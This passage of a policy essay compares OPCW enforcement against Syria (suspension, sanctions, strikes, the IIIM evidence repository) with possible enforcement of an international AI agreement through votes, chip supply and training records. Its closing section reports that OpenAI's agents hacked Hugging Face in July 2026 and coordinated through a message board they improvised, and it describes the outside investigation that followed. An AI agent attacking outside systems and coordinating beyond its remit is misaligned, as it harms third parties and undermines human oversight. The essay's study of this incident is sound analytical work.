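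The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, six years after it set the 90-day deadline. Qatar proposed the decision, 66 other states co-sponsored it, and the Council adopted it by consensus. Seven weeks earlier, the Director-General had reported that Syria had completed none of the required measures. At that point 19 of the inspectors' 26 issues were open, and Abdulghany notes that 19 were still open on 29 June. These issues concerned large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

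Associated Press (2026) described the decision to restore Syria's voting rights as a reward for constructive engagement. Syria's foreign ministry also treated it as a reward, saying it reflected international confidence in the country's transformation, according to AFP's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026). Voting rights had meant little to Assad, but they mattered to a government that wanted to end Syria's isolation. They were one of several rewards on offer. The day before, the United States had announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

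One argument for flexibility is that the new government may have been unable to meet the 2021 condition. It had inherited a secret programme with missing records, few people who understood it, and sites that Israel had bombed. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said he did not believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" would ever be possible. If he is right, the condition would have kept Syria suspended indefinitely, whatever the new government did. That government would have had less reason to keep opening sites, and the OPCW would have treated it the same as the government that hid the weapons.

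The Convention's wording also supports this argument. Article XII allows the Conference to suspend a member "until it undertakes the necessary action to conform with its obligations". This can be read to let a state return once it is seriously carrying out the required work, even if it has not finished. On that reading, the Conference set a stricter test in 2021 than the treaty required, and moved closer to the treaty's text in 2025.

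The argument against restoring Syria's vote is that the members announced a condition, failed to secure it and then dropped it. The next government to face suspension may expect the same treatment. A sentence disclaiming precedent has some legal value, but diplomats can still remember what happened. The phrase "any progress made" is also very loose. Assad's government could have pointed to its 20 amendments as progress, although it made many of them only after inspectors had caught it out. Once Syria had its vote back, the OPCW had less to offer in return for settling the other 19 issues.

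On balance the members were right to let Syria return, but they should have stated a better test. Unlike Assad's government, the new one let inspectors go where they asked, handed over records and declared what they found. In November 2025 the Conference could have made those acts the condition for restoring Syria's rights, which would have set a standard that a cooperative government could meet. Because it did not, a future violator can cite the Syrian case without having to show comparable cooperation.

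The OPCW kept its other means of control. On the day the Council restored Syria's rights, it also approved a plan for verifying the destruction of the bombs and arrangements for inspecting both new storage sites. It said it would keep monitoring Syria's progress, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. The decision did not affect anyone's criminal responsibility for the attacks.

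The permanent members of the Security Council all welcomed or accepted the reinstatement when they discussed it in early September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), but they still disagreed about the past. Russia's representative doubted that the newly discovered weapons had belonged to Assad's government, and pointed out that armed groups had held much of the country during the war. He also objected to the October 2025 decision that allows Syria and the Secretariat to agree to destroy unsafe finds on the spot without the Council's prior approval, and warned against setting dangerous precedents. China's representative wanted the OPCW to end its investigators' mandate once their work on Syria was complete.

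On 23 November 2026, members met for their first annual Conference since Syria's voting rights were reinstated. The agenda included electing 21 members of the Executive Council, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and Syria could again take part in such a vote. Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias in July, spoke of "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition reported that in early November her inspectors had found more equipment that Syria had probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons.

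Raed Al-Saleh, the Syrian minister who led his country's delegation, told the Conference that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. He had attended events around earlier sessions for the White Helmets, the volunteers who rescued people after air strikes, to speak for the victims of chemical attacks. The delegation asked for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and end the exceptional measures that still apply to Syria, Arab News reported. According to the Syrian state news agency SANA, Dallafior also wants the OPCW to treat Syria like any other member and said that her staff were drawing up plans for this. Neither report gives a deadline for resolving the remaining issues.

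### What a suspended state should lose under an AI agreement

Members of an AI agreement could suspend a violator's vote, as the OPCW did, but the Syrian case suggests that this is unlikely to change a determined government's mind. The vote would be worth more if members regularly used it to decide things that mattered to each of them. If they voted every year on how much compute a company may use to train a model, for example, a suspended state would have to accept limits set by its rivals. That would be a greater loss than anything Syria lost in 2021, but it would also give the state a stronger reason to leave the agreement.

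Members of an AI agreement could easily withhold shared safety research, because they would control it, but doing so could make an accident more likely. A state that has just broken the rules may be running the most dangerous systems, and it may run them less safely without the research. An accident could harm people in every other member state. Withholding warnings about serious incidents carries the same risk. The OPCW's members left Syria's right to emergency assistance in place, and members of an AI agreement would have an even better reason to keep sharing safety information.

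Access to advanced models is easier to use as a penalty. A company that runs a model in its own data centres can cut off users in a particular country within hours and reconnect them just as quickly. This would hurt a state whose businesses and ministries depended on foreign models. It would hurt the United States or China much less, because they have their own, and it would not work for models that anyone can download and run.

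Chips matter to every state that wants to train large models, and few countries can make the most advanced ones. Stopping supplies would take effect slowly, because the chips already in a country's data centres would keep working. Suppliers also cannot threaten to withhold chips they already refuse to sell. Given the existing American export controls, suspension could deprive China of chips only if the agreement first gave it the right to buy them, which Washington would probably regard as a large concession.

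The more a suspension hurts a state, the more likely that state is to withdraw or shut out the inspectors. Syria did not leave the Convention, but leaving would have gained it little because Resolution 2118 would still have bound it. An AI agreement would probably lack such a resolution, at least against a permanent member, so a state that withdrew could escape its duties altogether.

Syria instead remained a member and obstructed the inspectors. For an AI agreement, losing inspectors' access could be worse than the original breach. Other governments at least know what a company is doing if it exceeds a compute limit while inspectors are in its data centre. If the company's government expels the inspectors in retaliation for a suspension, other governments may learn of the next violation only after the model is in use. Members should therefore be reluctant to impose a severe penalty for a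 small breach that inspectors can still monitor.

The agreement could reduce this danger by reserving the heaviest penalty, such as the loss of chip supplies, for states that end inspections. A state that broke a limit but continued to admit inspectors would lose its vote and perhaps some access to foreign models. The treaty should also require long notice before withdrawal, with inspections continuing throughout the notice period. It could not physically force a state to open a data centre, and a powerful state might accept the full penalty. But the state would still face a further penalty after the first suspension, whereas the OPCW had already used the only formal penalty it could impose on Syria by itself.

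Suspension would also have to come sooner than it did at the OPCW, which took 378 days after the attribution report. The best part of its procedure was deciding in July 2020 what would follow if Syria missed the deadline. An AI agreement could go further by having suspension take effect automatically at the deadline unless a majority of the other members voted to stop it. That would be risky if the finding were wrong, so the accused state would need a quick appeal to an independent panel.

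The conditions for restoring a state's rights need as much care. A state that admits inspectors, stops a forbidden training run and lets staff testify may still be unable to prove that it has accounted for every copy of a model, since someone could have secretly copied the files onto a few storage drives. If the agreement demanded complete proof, its members might have to choose between excluding the state permanently and improvising an exception, as OPCW members had to in 2025.

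Staged conditions would avoid that choice. The state could regain access to foreign models once it admitted inspectors and gave them its records, and regain chip supplies once the inspectors confirmed that the forbidden work had stopped. It could regain its vote after a further period without violations. If it later shut the inspectors out, it should lose the restored rights at once, without another year of requests, reports and votes.

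## Sanctions and strikes by coalitions of states

Suspension deprived Syria of a vote in the OPCW that it did not need. Governments that wanted stronger penalties had to act under their own laws, and some had begun years before the OPCW suspended Syria. They froze the assets of Syrian officials and scientists and restricted exports to the country. Some also fired missiles at Syrian military sites in 2017 and 2018.

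### Who the sanctions targeted

The United States acted first, sanctioning 18 senior figures in the Syrian regime on 12 January 2017, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2017). The sanctions came after the Joint Investigative Mechanism had attributed three chlorine attacks to Syria's forces. Russia and China vetoed Security Council sanctions in February, and in April Syria's air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun.

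On 24 April, 20 days after that attack, the US Treasury sanctioned 271 employees of the Scientific Studies and Research Center, the Syrian agency that developed chemical weapons. The Treasury called this one of its largest sanctions actions ever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. announces ‘sweeping’ sanctions on Syrian scientists for chemical attack* (2017). It acted under Executive Order 13582, which targets the Syrian government and its supporters.

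The Treasury said that the 271 staff members had expertise in chemistry or related fields, had worked for the chemical weapons programme since at least 2012, or both. It did not claim that all of them had worked on the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun. The Wisconsin Project's *Treasury Takes Aim at Staff of Key Syrian Proliferator* concluded that the aim was to punish the centre rather than any one person for their contribution. This approach let the Treasury act within three weeks, but a junior chemist received the same penalty as the people who ran the programme.

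The sanctions blocked any property the employees had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with them. Scientific American's *U.S. Penalizes Syrian Weapons Scientists after Sarin Attack* (2017) warned that this might have little impact. That seems right, since few government chemists in Damascus probably had American bank accounts. The sanctions would have mattered more if they deterred foreign banks and equipment suppliers from doing business with the centre.

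In March 2018 the European Union added a senior military official and three of the centre's scientists to its existing Syria sanctions list, according to the Council of the EU's *Use of chemical weapons in Syria* (2018). France wanted a quicker way to sanction people of any nationality, and the EU adopted one on 15 October 2018. The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees New Sanctions Regime Targeting Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks* (2018) reported that France proposed it in response to what Paris and London called repeated use of chemical weapons by Russia and Syria.

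The Council of the EU created the new regime through two legal acts. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2018/1544* (2018), based on Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, provides for travel bans and asset freezes. A companion regulation, based on Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, binds banks and companies directly. The EU can list people who use, make, store or transfer chemical weapons, prepare to use them, or finance or encourage any of this. It must give listed people its reasons and review the listing if they submit observations.

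EU member states must also agree unanimously on every listing, so each government has a veto. The procedure worked against Syria because no EU government was determined to protect it. The EU first used the regime nine months after the chlorine attack on Douma. On 21 January 2019 it listed the research centre, five Syrians linked to it, and four Russians over the Salisbury poisoning, according to WiredGov's *Chemical weapons* (2019).

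France had also acted alone, freezing the assets of 25 people and companies suspected of helping the centre in January 2018. Britain sanctioned people through the EU until the end of 2020, when its own chemical weapons sanctions regulations took over.

| Date | Who acted | Targets | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2017 | United States | 18 senior regime figures | US executive orders |
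| 24 April 2017 | United States | 271 research centre employees | Executive Order 13582 |
| 23 January 2018 | France | 25 people and companies | French asset-freezing law |
| 19 March 2018 | EU | One military official, three scientists | EU sanctions on Syria |
| 21 January 2019 | EU, including Britain | The research centre and five people linked to it | EU chemical weapons regime |

### The Partnership against Impunity

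France announced its asset freezes on the day it launched the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons in Paris. Russia had closed the Joint Investigative Mechanism two months earlier, and the White House said Russia's vetoes made the Partnership especially critical. The day before the launch, there were reports that a suspected chlorine attack had sickened 21 people in Eastern Ghouta.

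*World powers step up pressure on Syria, Russia over chemical attacks* (Manila Bulletin, 2018) reports that 24 nations approved the Partnership, while *New Group Challenges CW 'Impunity'* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) puts attendance at about 25. Forty states and the EU had joined by April 2020, according to *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (French Foreign Ministry). Members promised to preserve and share evidence, use sanctions where appropriate, and publish the names of those they sanctioned. These commitments were political and did not legally require members to impose sanctions.

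The Partnership was more useful for organising governments than for punishing Syria. SCM's *33 countries call for giving the OPCW the mandate to attribute responsibility* (2018) reported that experts and diplomats from 33 countries met in Paris in May 2018 and called for an international mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The OPCW Conference voted for one the following month. The vote might have succeeded without the Partnership, but its members had agreed on what they wanted before they had to win over the rest of the Conference.

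### Collective measures on exports

National sanctions could not stop a supplier in a country that had imposed none. The third step of Article XII of the Convention partly remedies this by letting the Conference recommend collective measures to all its members. The Conference first used this step on 30 November 2023, on a proposal from 48 countries, according to OPCW (2023). Newsday reported 69 votes in favour, 10 against and 45 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the proposal needed 53 of 79 votes. It passed with 18 fewer votes than the suspension of 2021.

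The text of the decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023), recommended three things:

1. Members should stop the supply to Syria of listed chemical ingredients, dual-use manufacturing equipment and related technology, including supply by their nationals or on their ships and aircraft.
2. They should take other suitable measures on toxic chemicals, and on the means of delivering them, that might help Syria's programme.
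3. They should assist criminal investigations into the attacks and support the General Assembly's evidence repository.

The list of chemicals and equipment came from a 2006 UN document, which the Security Council had used for its sanctions on North Korea. The Conference could use the Council's technical work without its permission. But the Conference could only recommend the restrictions, "in accordance with national laws", so a member that kept selling to Syria did not breach the decision.

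The recommendation did give legal cover to governments willing to restrict chemical exports to Syria. Article XI of the Convention bars members from restricting trade in chemicals among themselves in ways incompatible with their obligations under the Convention. A government that cut off Syria could now cite a decision of the whole membership that Syria had seriously damaged the Convention.

The decision's practical value is less clear. Western governments already had their own restrictions, and the decision came a year before Assad fell and more than five years after the last attack that OPCW investigators have attributed to his forces. Syria's foreign ministry rejected it as an expression of "Western hatred towards developing countries", according to SpaceWar's *Damascus 'rejects' watchdog vote curbing chemical exports to Syria* (2023).

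One paragraph could matter more in future. If the OPCW finds that another member state has used chemical weapons, the Director-General must report, without another vote, the information he or she has on transfers of listed chemicals to that state.

### What a state may do without the Council

A state may refuse visas, end aid or stop selling its goods to another state without the Security Council's permission, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A state may take them even if the target has not breached any obligation, and most of the visa bans and export restrictions on Syria fall into this category.

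A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to the target but becomes lawful because the target broke the law first. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state taking countermeasures must first call on the violator to comply, must keep its response proportionate, and must stop once the violator complies. It may use countermeasures only to bring about compliance, not to punish, and it may not use force.

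It can be unclear whether a sanction breaches international law and so must be justified as a countermeasure. In February 2012 the EU froze the assets of Syria's central bank as part of its wider response to the war. Some lawyers think freezing a foreign central bank's assets breaches state immunity and is lawful only as a countermeasure. Others reply that immunity protects a state from foreign courts and does not apply when a government orders a freeze, so the EU did not breach it.

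Who may take countermeasures is also disputed. If one state seizes another's ship, the second state is directly injured and can respond. When Syria's government gassed people in Syria, it broke an obligation it owed to every other member of the Convention, but it did not directly injure another state. Under the Commission's articles, any member could demand that it stop. The Commission failed to agree on whether members could also take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures" but does not define them.

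Opponents of countermeasures by third states find their strongest legal support in a 1986 judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's conduct towards its neighbours could not justify countermeasures by the United States. They also fear that powerful states would act as judge and enforcer wherever their interests were at stake. Supporters answer that governments have often imposed such measures, and that a ban would leave nobody able to respond when a government attacks its own people.

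The supporters have the better case when an impartial body has already found a serious breach, because the responding states are then not relying on their own accusation. This was true of Syria from 2016. However, the practice the supporters cite is mostly Western, and many states elsewhere object to sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised.

The missile strikes came much faster than the sanctions but had a much weaker legal basis. In 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase less than three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. On 14 April 2018, a week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites that they linked to the chemical weapons programme. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and neither justification applied. Britain argued that a state may exceptionally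 use force to relieve extreme humanitarian distress, a rule that most governments have never accepted. Only three Council members voted for Russia's text condemning the 2018 strikes, but the others may have sympathised with the strikes without believing they were legal. Chemical attacks continued after the 2017 strike. Syrian aircraft dropped chlorine on Saraqib ten months later and on Douma two months after that.

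### Did the attacks stop?

The Joint Investigative Mechanism and the OPCW's investigators have attributed ten attacks to Assad's forces. By year they are as follows:

| Year | Attacks | Places |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | Talmenes |
| 2015 | 2 | Sarmin, Qmenas |
| 2016 | 1 | Kafr Zeita |
| 2017 | 4 | Ltamenah (three attacks), Khan Shaykhun |
| 2018 | 2 | Saraqib, Douma |
| 2019–2024 | 0 | – |

Eight of the ten cases in the table came before the first American strike, two came between the strikes, and none came after the second. This pattern is consistent with deterrence but does not establish it, because the table does not measure how often Syria used chemical weapons. Investigators chose these few cases from a much longer list, partly according to the evidence available.

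Other counts are far higher. The Syrian Archive, which collects videos and other records of the war, had documented more than 200 chemical attacks since 2011 by the time of the EU's 2019 listings, according to The New Arab's *EU sanctions Syrian regime figures over chemical weapon attacks*. In a 2021 statement published by HSToday, the US government counted at least 50 chemical weapons uses by Assad's regime since Syria joined the Convention. The totals cover different periods and use different standards of proof, and neither source gives yearly figures.

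SNHR, the Syrian human rights organisation, attributes 217 chemical attacks to Assad's government and groups them by Security Council resolution. It counts 33 before resolution 2118 in September 2013, and 69 between then and March 2015, when the Council condemned the use of chlorine. It counts another 56, or about 11 a month, in the five months before the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015, and only 59 since then.

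Those figures suggest that the rate of attacks fell well before the coalitions acted. Even if all 59 later attacks had taken place before the first American strike in April 2017, the rate would have been about three a month. The creation of the Mechanism may have made Syrian commanders more careful. However, Russia began its air campaign in Syria only weeks later, in September 2015. The campaign gave Assad's forces much greater conventional firepower, so they may have had less use for chlorine.

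The end of the attributed attacks in 2018 has just as many possible explanations. The Douma attack came near the end of a siege, and the rebels there agreed to leave within days. Assad's forces recaptured the rest of Eastern Ghouta that month and most of southern Syria by the end of July. They had often used chlorine to drive fighters and civilians out of besieged areas, and few such areas were left. The second missile strike and the OPCW's vote on attribution happened in the same four months.

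Russia's vetoes reduced the risk that Syria would face penalties for further attacks, but each attack embarrassed Russia and risked an American strike near Russian forces. Moscow may therefore have told Assad to stop. Without records of what Syrian and Russian commanders discussed, nobody can tell whether it did or how much that mattered.

The strikes probably had some effect on the Syrian government's decisions, since they were the only response that destroyed anything it valued. There is less reason to think the sanctions on scientists did. But Syria kept its hidden munitions throughout. The United States also accused Syria of using chlorine in Latakia province in May 2019, a year after the second strike, although OPCW investigators have not attributed that attack.

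### Lifting the sanctions

Governments lifted most sanctions on Syria because Assad fell, before the chemical weapons issue was resolved. The EU lifted its economic sanctions in May 2025, except those based on security grounds, according to The Brussels Times' *EU renews sanctions against persons from Syria's former al-Assad regime*. President Trump announced that month that he would end American sanctions, and on 30 June he revoked Executive Order 13582 and most of the sanctions programme. Congress repealed the Caesar Act, its harshest sanctions law on Syria, in December. When the EU and Trump acted, OPCW inspectors had been visiting sites for only a few months, and Syria had completed none of the disarmament measures the OPCW demanded in 2020.

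Western governments wanted Syria to rebuild and the new government to survive. Keeping broad sanctions until inspectors had settled every old question would have punished Syrians for weapons that the previous government had hidden from them. But by lifting those sanctions, the coalitions gave up most of their economic leverage before they knew what remained of the chemical programme. The new government has cooperated anyway, so the risk was worth taking in this case.

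Narrower measures lasted longer. The EU still sanctions people linked to Assad because it believes their networks could undermine the transition and hinder accountability. In October 2026 it extended its chemical weapons sanctions regime to 2031 and renewed the individual listings for a year (*EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031*, The Brussels Times). Nine other European states aligned with the decision.

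ABC Color's *La UE prorroga hasta 2031 su régimen de sanciones por armas químicas* (2026) reports that seven of the 31 people and two of the six organisations listed are linked to Syria's old programme. The organisations are the research centre and a metals company that supplied it, and the people are five of the centre's officials and the company's two owners. The others listed are Russian. Because these listings concern what particular people did, the EU could lift its wider sanctions without removing them from the list.

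### Chips as leverage

The coalitions against Syria tried to cut off goods that many countries make and ordinary industries need. Isopropanol, an ingredient of sarin, is a common cleaning alcohol, and water companies use chlorine. Governments had to rely on exporters to notice suspicious orders, and prosecutors could act only after an illegal sale.

Advanced AI chips come from far fewer places. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory. If those four governments agreed, they could stop most new supplies to a violator without asking the Security Council. The coalitions never had that much control over what Syria needed.

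*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this concentration to enforce a halt to large training runs. Its three points of control are the factory, the distribution of chips, and customers' access to them. Governments would register chips, record each change of owner and check who was buying. These records would help even if nobody broke the AI agreement, because inspectors would know which data centres to visit.

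Recent American policy shows how hard it is to use chip controls to press a state to follow a rule. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it reversed the decision. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened access again. This record would give a Chinese official little reason to believe that good conduct on safety would secure a steady supply of chips.

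Smugglers have also weakened the controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The width of that range is a problem because a government cannot enforce a compute limit if it does not know how many chips the other side has. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had uncovered a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

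Substitution is slower but could do more lasting damage to the leverage. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, but warned that China was catching up quickly. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. The regulators accepted worse chips for a time to build up domestic suppliers, as a government might if it expected foreign suppliers to cut it off.

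Better algorithms have a similar effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of capability, so any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. A violator could also do more with the chips it already had. The case for using chip supply to enforce an agreement is therefore strongest in the next few years, while substitutes are still inferior.

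Hardware changes could make a chip cut-off take effect sooner. One proposal is to build chips that need a periodically renewed licence to run at full capacity. An international body could then withhold licences from a violator's existing data centres as well as block new deliveries. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these hardware mechanisms are not ready to use. China would also have little reason to install such chips if the United States controlled the licences, so a body that neither government controlled would have to issue them.

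Amodei has proposed that a coalition of democracies share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that such a coalition could not see into many of the places where the risks lie, and would struggle to persuade excluded states that its rules were legitimate. A coalition can learn a good deal from sales records and intelligence, but it has no right to inspect a Chinese data centre. Wider membership does not guarantee that the accused will accept a decision. Assad's government blamed Western hatred even for the OPCW vote of 2023. Other states may still find a decision easier to accept if they had a vote on it.

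An AI agreement could keep the coalition's leverage while dealing with part of Ryan's objection. Any state that accepted inspections could join and buy chips on agreed terms. If an independent panel found a breach, the treaty would authorise every member to stop supplying the violator, including members the breach had not injured. Without that authorisation, governments would again dispute who may take countermeasures, because a forbidden training run may not have harmed anyone yet.

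All of this assumes that the violator is not the United States. If the United States broke the agreement, the other states could not cut off its supply of American chip designs. They could in theory stop shipments of Taiwanese-made chips, South Korean memory and ASML's chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American technology, which Washington already uses to control where the company sells them. American companies would also keep the chips already in their data centres, which could run for years.

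China has shown that the United States can be vulnerable to a supplier. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons manufacturers need, and in October it suspended its newest controls as part of a trade truce with Trump. Beijing could threaten similar restrictions to deter an American breach of an AI agreement, but because the two countries are rivals, the threat would easily turn into an ordinary trade war. Smaller members could close their markets to the offending company's models or refuse it sites for new data centres. Those measures would cost the company money but would not stop it from training models in the United States.

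The states with the most leverage over the United States are therefore its closest allies and its main rival, and each has strong reasons not to use that leverage just to uphold an AI rule. They might agree in advance on a modest response, such as barring from their markets any model that an independent panel had found to breach the agreement. Each government could do that under its own law, and the United States would have no vote on it.

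## The General Assembly's evidence repository for Syria

Coalition sanctions could freeze a Syrian officer's assets, but only a court could convict him. In May 2014 Russia and China had vetoed a Security Council resolution referring Syria to the International Criminal Court, and no other international court could try the attacks. On 21 December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no member has a veto, created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), based in Geneva, to keep the evidence until a court could use it.

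### The vote and Russia's objection

Liechtenstein drafted the resolution and 58 countries co-sponsored it, according to *UN votes to set up panel to prepare Syria war crimes cases*. The voting record for resolution 71/248, *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to Assist in the Investigation and Prosecution* (UN General Assembly, 2016), shows 105 votes in favour, 15 against and 52 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2016) lists Russia, China, Iran and Syria among the 15. The resolution would have passed even under the two-thirds rule that the UN Charter sets for important questions, which would have required 80 of the 120 votes cast.

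In a letter to the Secretary-General in February 2017, Russia argued that analysing evidence and preparing files is a prosecutor's work, that the Charter gives the Assembly no power to prosecute, and that the Assembly cannot give a subsidiary body powers it lacks itself. Syria's ambassador, Bashar Jaafari, called the IIIM an interference in his country's internal affairs. Opponents could also cite Article 12 of the Charter, which stops the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is exercising its functions over it.

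Supporters could reply that Article 22 lets the Assembly create any body it needs for its work, including promoting human rights. UN commissions of inquiry had collected evidence of crimes for years, and the IIIM cannot charge, arrest or try anyone. As for Article 12, the International Court of Justice noted in 2004 that the Assembly and the Council were increasingly dealing with the same matter in parallel.

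The IIIM now describes its own role as "quasi-prosecutorial", which supports Russia's objection about the nature of its work. But a file has no legal force until a national prosecutor chooses to use it, and that prosecutor's powers come from national law. The UN General Assembly's resolution merely "calls upon" all states to cooperate, so a government that refuses does not breach it. These limits make the IIIM easier to defend in law but also easier for governments to ignore.

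### How the IIIM works

The IIIM collects material from governments, UN bodies, Syrian and international organisations, and witnesses. Its staff keep a chain of custody for each item, so that a defence lawyer cannot easily argue that someone altered a video or document. Analysts then study how military and security bodies worked, link crimes to the people responsible, and build case files for prosecutors.

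When a prosecutor asks for help, the staff search the repository, find and interview witnesses, or testify in court as experts. Since Assad fell, prosecutors have also wanted help tracing suspects who fled Syria and copying official documents there.

The IIIM depends on consent at almost every stage. It has no subpoena power, and it needs a government's permission to work on that government's territory. Sources can limit how it uses what they provide. Its terms of reference also forbid it to share evidence for a trial that could end in a death sentence.

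The figures below come from the IIIM's *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026), which covers the year to 31 January 2026.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requests received since it began work | 544, from 17 jurisdictions |
| Requests received in the past year | 107 |
| Investigations and prosecutions behind the requests | 362, of which it had assisted 259 |
| Batches of evidence processed in 2025 | 96 |
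| Staff | 54 on the regular budget, 16 on voluntary funds |
| Proposed regular budget for 2026 | 14.5 per cent below 2025, with 12 fewer posts |
| Estimated funding gap for 2026 | $7.5 million |

A batch can be one witness interview or a whole hard drive, so the figure of 96 is a poor measure of volume. The staffing figures are more informative. The IIIM relied on voluntary contributions until 2020, when the UN's regular budget began to cover it, and that budget has not grown since. In 2024 it lost another 18 posts when its trust fund ran out. It now turns down some requests for analysis and witness interviews, and takes longer to answer the rest. Its opponents could not veto its creation, but lack of money has limited its work without anyone having to vote against it.

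The OPCW has a duty to help the IIIM. Diplomat Magazine notes that the June 2018 decision on attribution also required the OPCW's Technical Secretariat to preserve information and provide it to investigators. The OPCW and the IIIM signed a memorandum of understanding that September. In the year to January 2026, the IIIM received material from the OPCW's investigation of the Douma attack, at least two years after the OPCW had published its finding.

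The arrangement has still left gaps in the evidence. The IIIM has paused its case file on chemical and conventional attacks in 2017. Four of the ten chemical attacks that investigators have attributed to Assad's forces took place that year. To finish the file, the IIIM needs access to Syrian government archives and witnesses in Syria, and more material from the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission. It also asks international organisations to redact only what they must and to share material in a form that courts can use.

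### Access to Syria and control of the evidence

The head of the IIIM, Robert Petit, first went to Damascus on 21 December 2024, two weeks after Assad fell, and his staff have visited almost every month since the start of 2025. Syria had voted against creating the IIIM, but its new foreign minister, Asaad Al-Shaibani, attended the 2025 UN General Assembly debate on the IIIM's work. The government then helped the IIIM collect evidence in Syria for two foreign requests, one of which concerned chemical weapons.

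The IIIM has been slower to gain permanent access. In May 2025 it asked to open an office in Damascus, and later asked to send a liaison officer in the meantime. Both requests were still pending in February 2026. By April, Syria had authorised investigative work on its territory, including at a detention facility, and had agreed to an evidence officer in Damascus, according to the IIIM's *General Assembly Briefing on Syria* (2026).

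Syria holds archives that foreign prosecutors want, but its government plans its own trials. The IIIM has material that would help those trials, but it may have to withhold it because Syrian law still allows the death penalty. The Syrian government would then have a reason to keep its archives, since it would receive little in return for sharing them.

Keeping a copy abroad also makes sense because the IIIM's mandate covers crimes by every side, and some members of the new government belonged to armed groups that fought in the war. Petit told the Assembly that victims did not want selective justice. Syria could keep the originals, which its courts and historians will need, while the IIIM keeps authenticated copies that no Syrian government can destroy.

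### Value without deterrence

When the Assembly voted, Balkees Jarrah of Human Rights Watch said that perpetrators now knew investigators would collect evidence of their crimes. But six of the ten attacks attributed to Assad's forces came after the vote, the first of them three months later. A pilot or general in Damascus could reasonably expect never to appear before a foreign court, and the IIIM's work had no consequences for him until a court had him in custody.

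The IIIM is valuable because it keeps trials possible by preserving evidence before witnesses die or forget and people delete videos. In 2016 nobody knew that Assad would fall eight years later, and collecting the evidence afterwards would have been much harder. Prosecutors have since used IIIM material in cases that led to convictions in several European countries and to French arrest warrants for Assad and other officials. The resolution also sets no expiry date, so Russia has had no yearly chance to close the IIIM as it closed the Joint Investigative Mechanism.

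### Which AI records could prove a breach

An AI agreement would need to preserve different evidence. The most useful records would probably be these:

| Record | What it can show | How fast it can disappear | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How much compute a company has | Days or weeks, since someone must move the hardware | Chip makers, shippers, customs offices |
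| Power use | When a data centre ran at full load, but not why | Slowly, if an outside supplier keeps the data | The electricity supplier |
| Training logs | The size and dates of a training run | Minutes | Often nobody outside the company |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | What the model can do | Minutes, though hidden copies may survive | Anyone who received or stole a copy |
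| Internal messages | Who knew about the breach and who ordered it | Minutes, or on a routine deletion date | Recipients, including former staff |

The records that last longest, such as power bills, reveal the least about what a company trained. A power bill might justify an inspection, but it would rarely prove a breach by itself. The strongest evidence is in the logs and model weights, which the company controls and can delete before a committee has met. The Assembly created the IIIM more than three years after the Ghouta attack. An AI evidence repository that was also created after the first accusation would come far too late to preserve that evidence.

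### What OpenAI let investigators see

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what investigators can learn from such records when the company cooperates. The attack by OpenAI's agents ended on 13 July, and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings 44 days later, on 26 August. The quickest official finding of who had carried out a chemical attack in Syria took more than six months. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the 91-page outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

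METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use to analyse the material.

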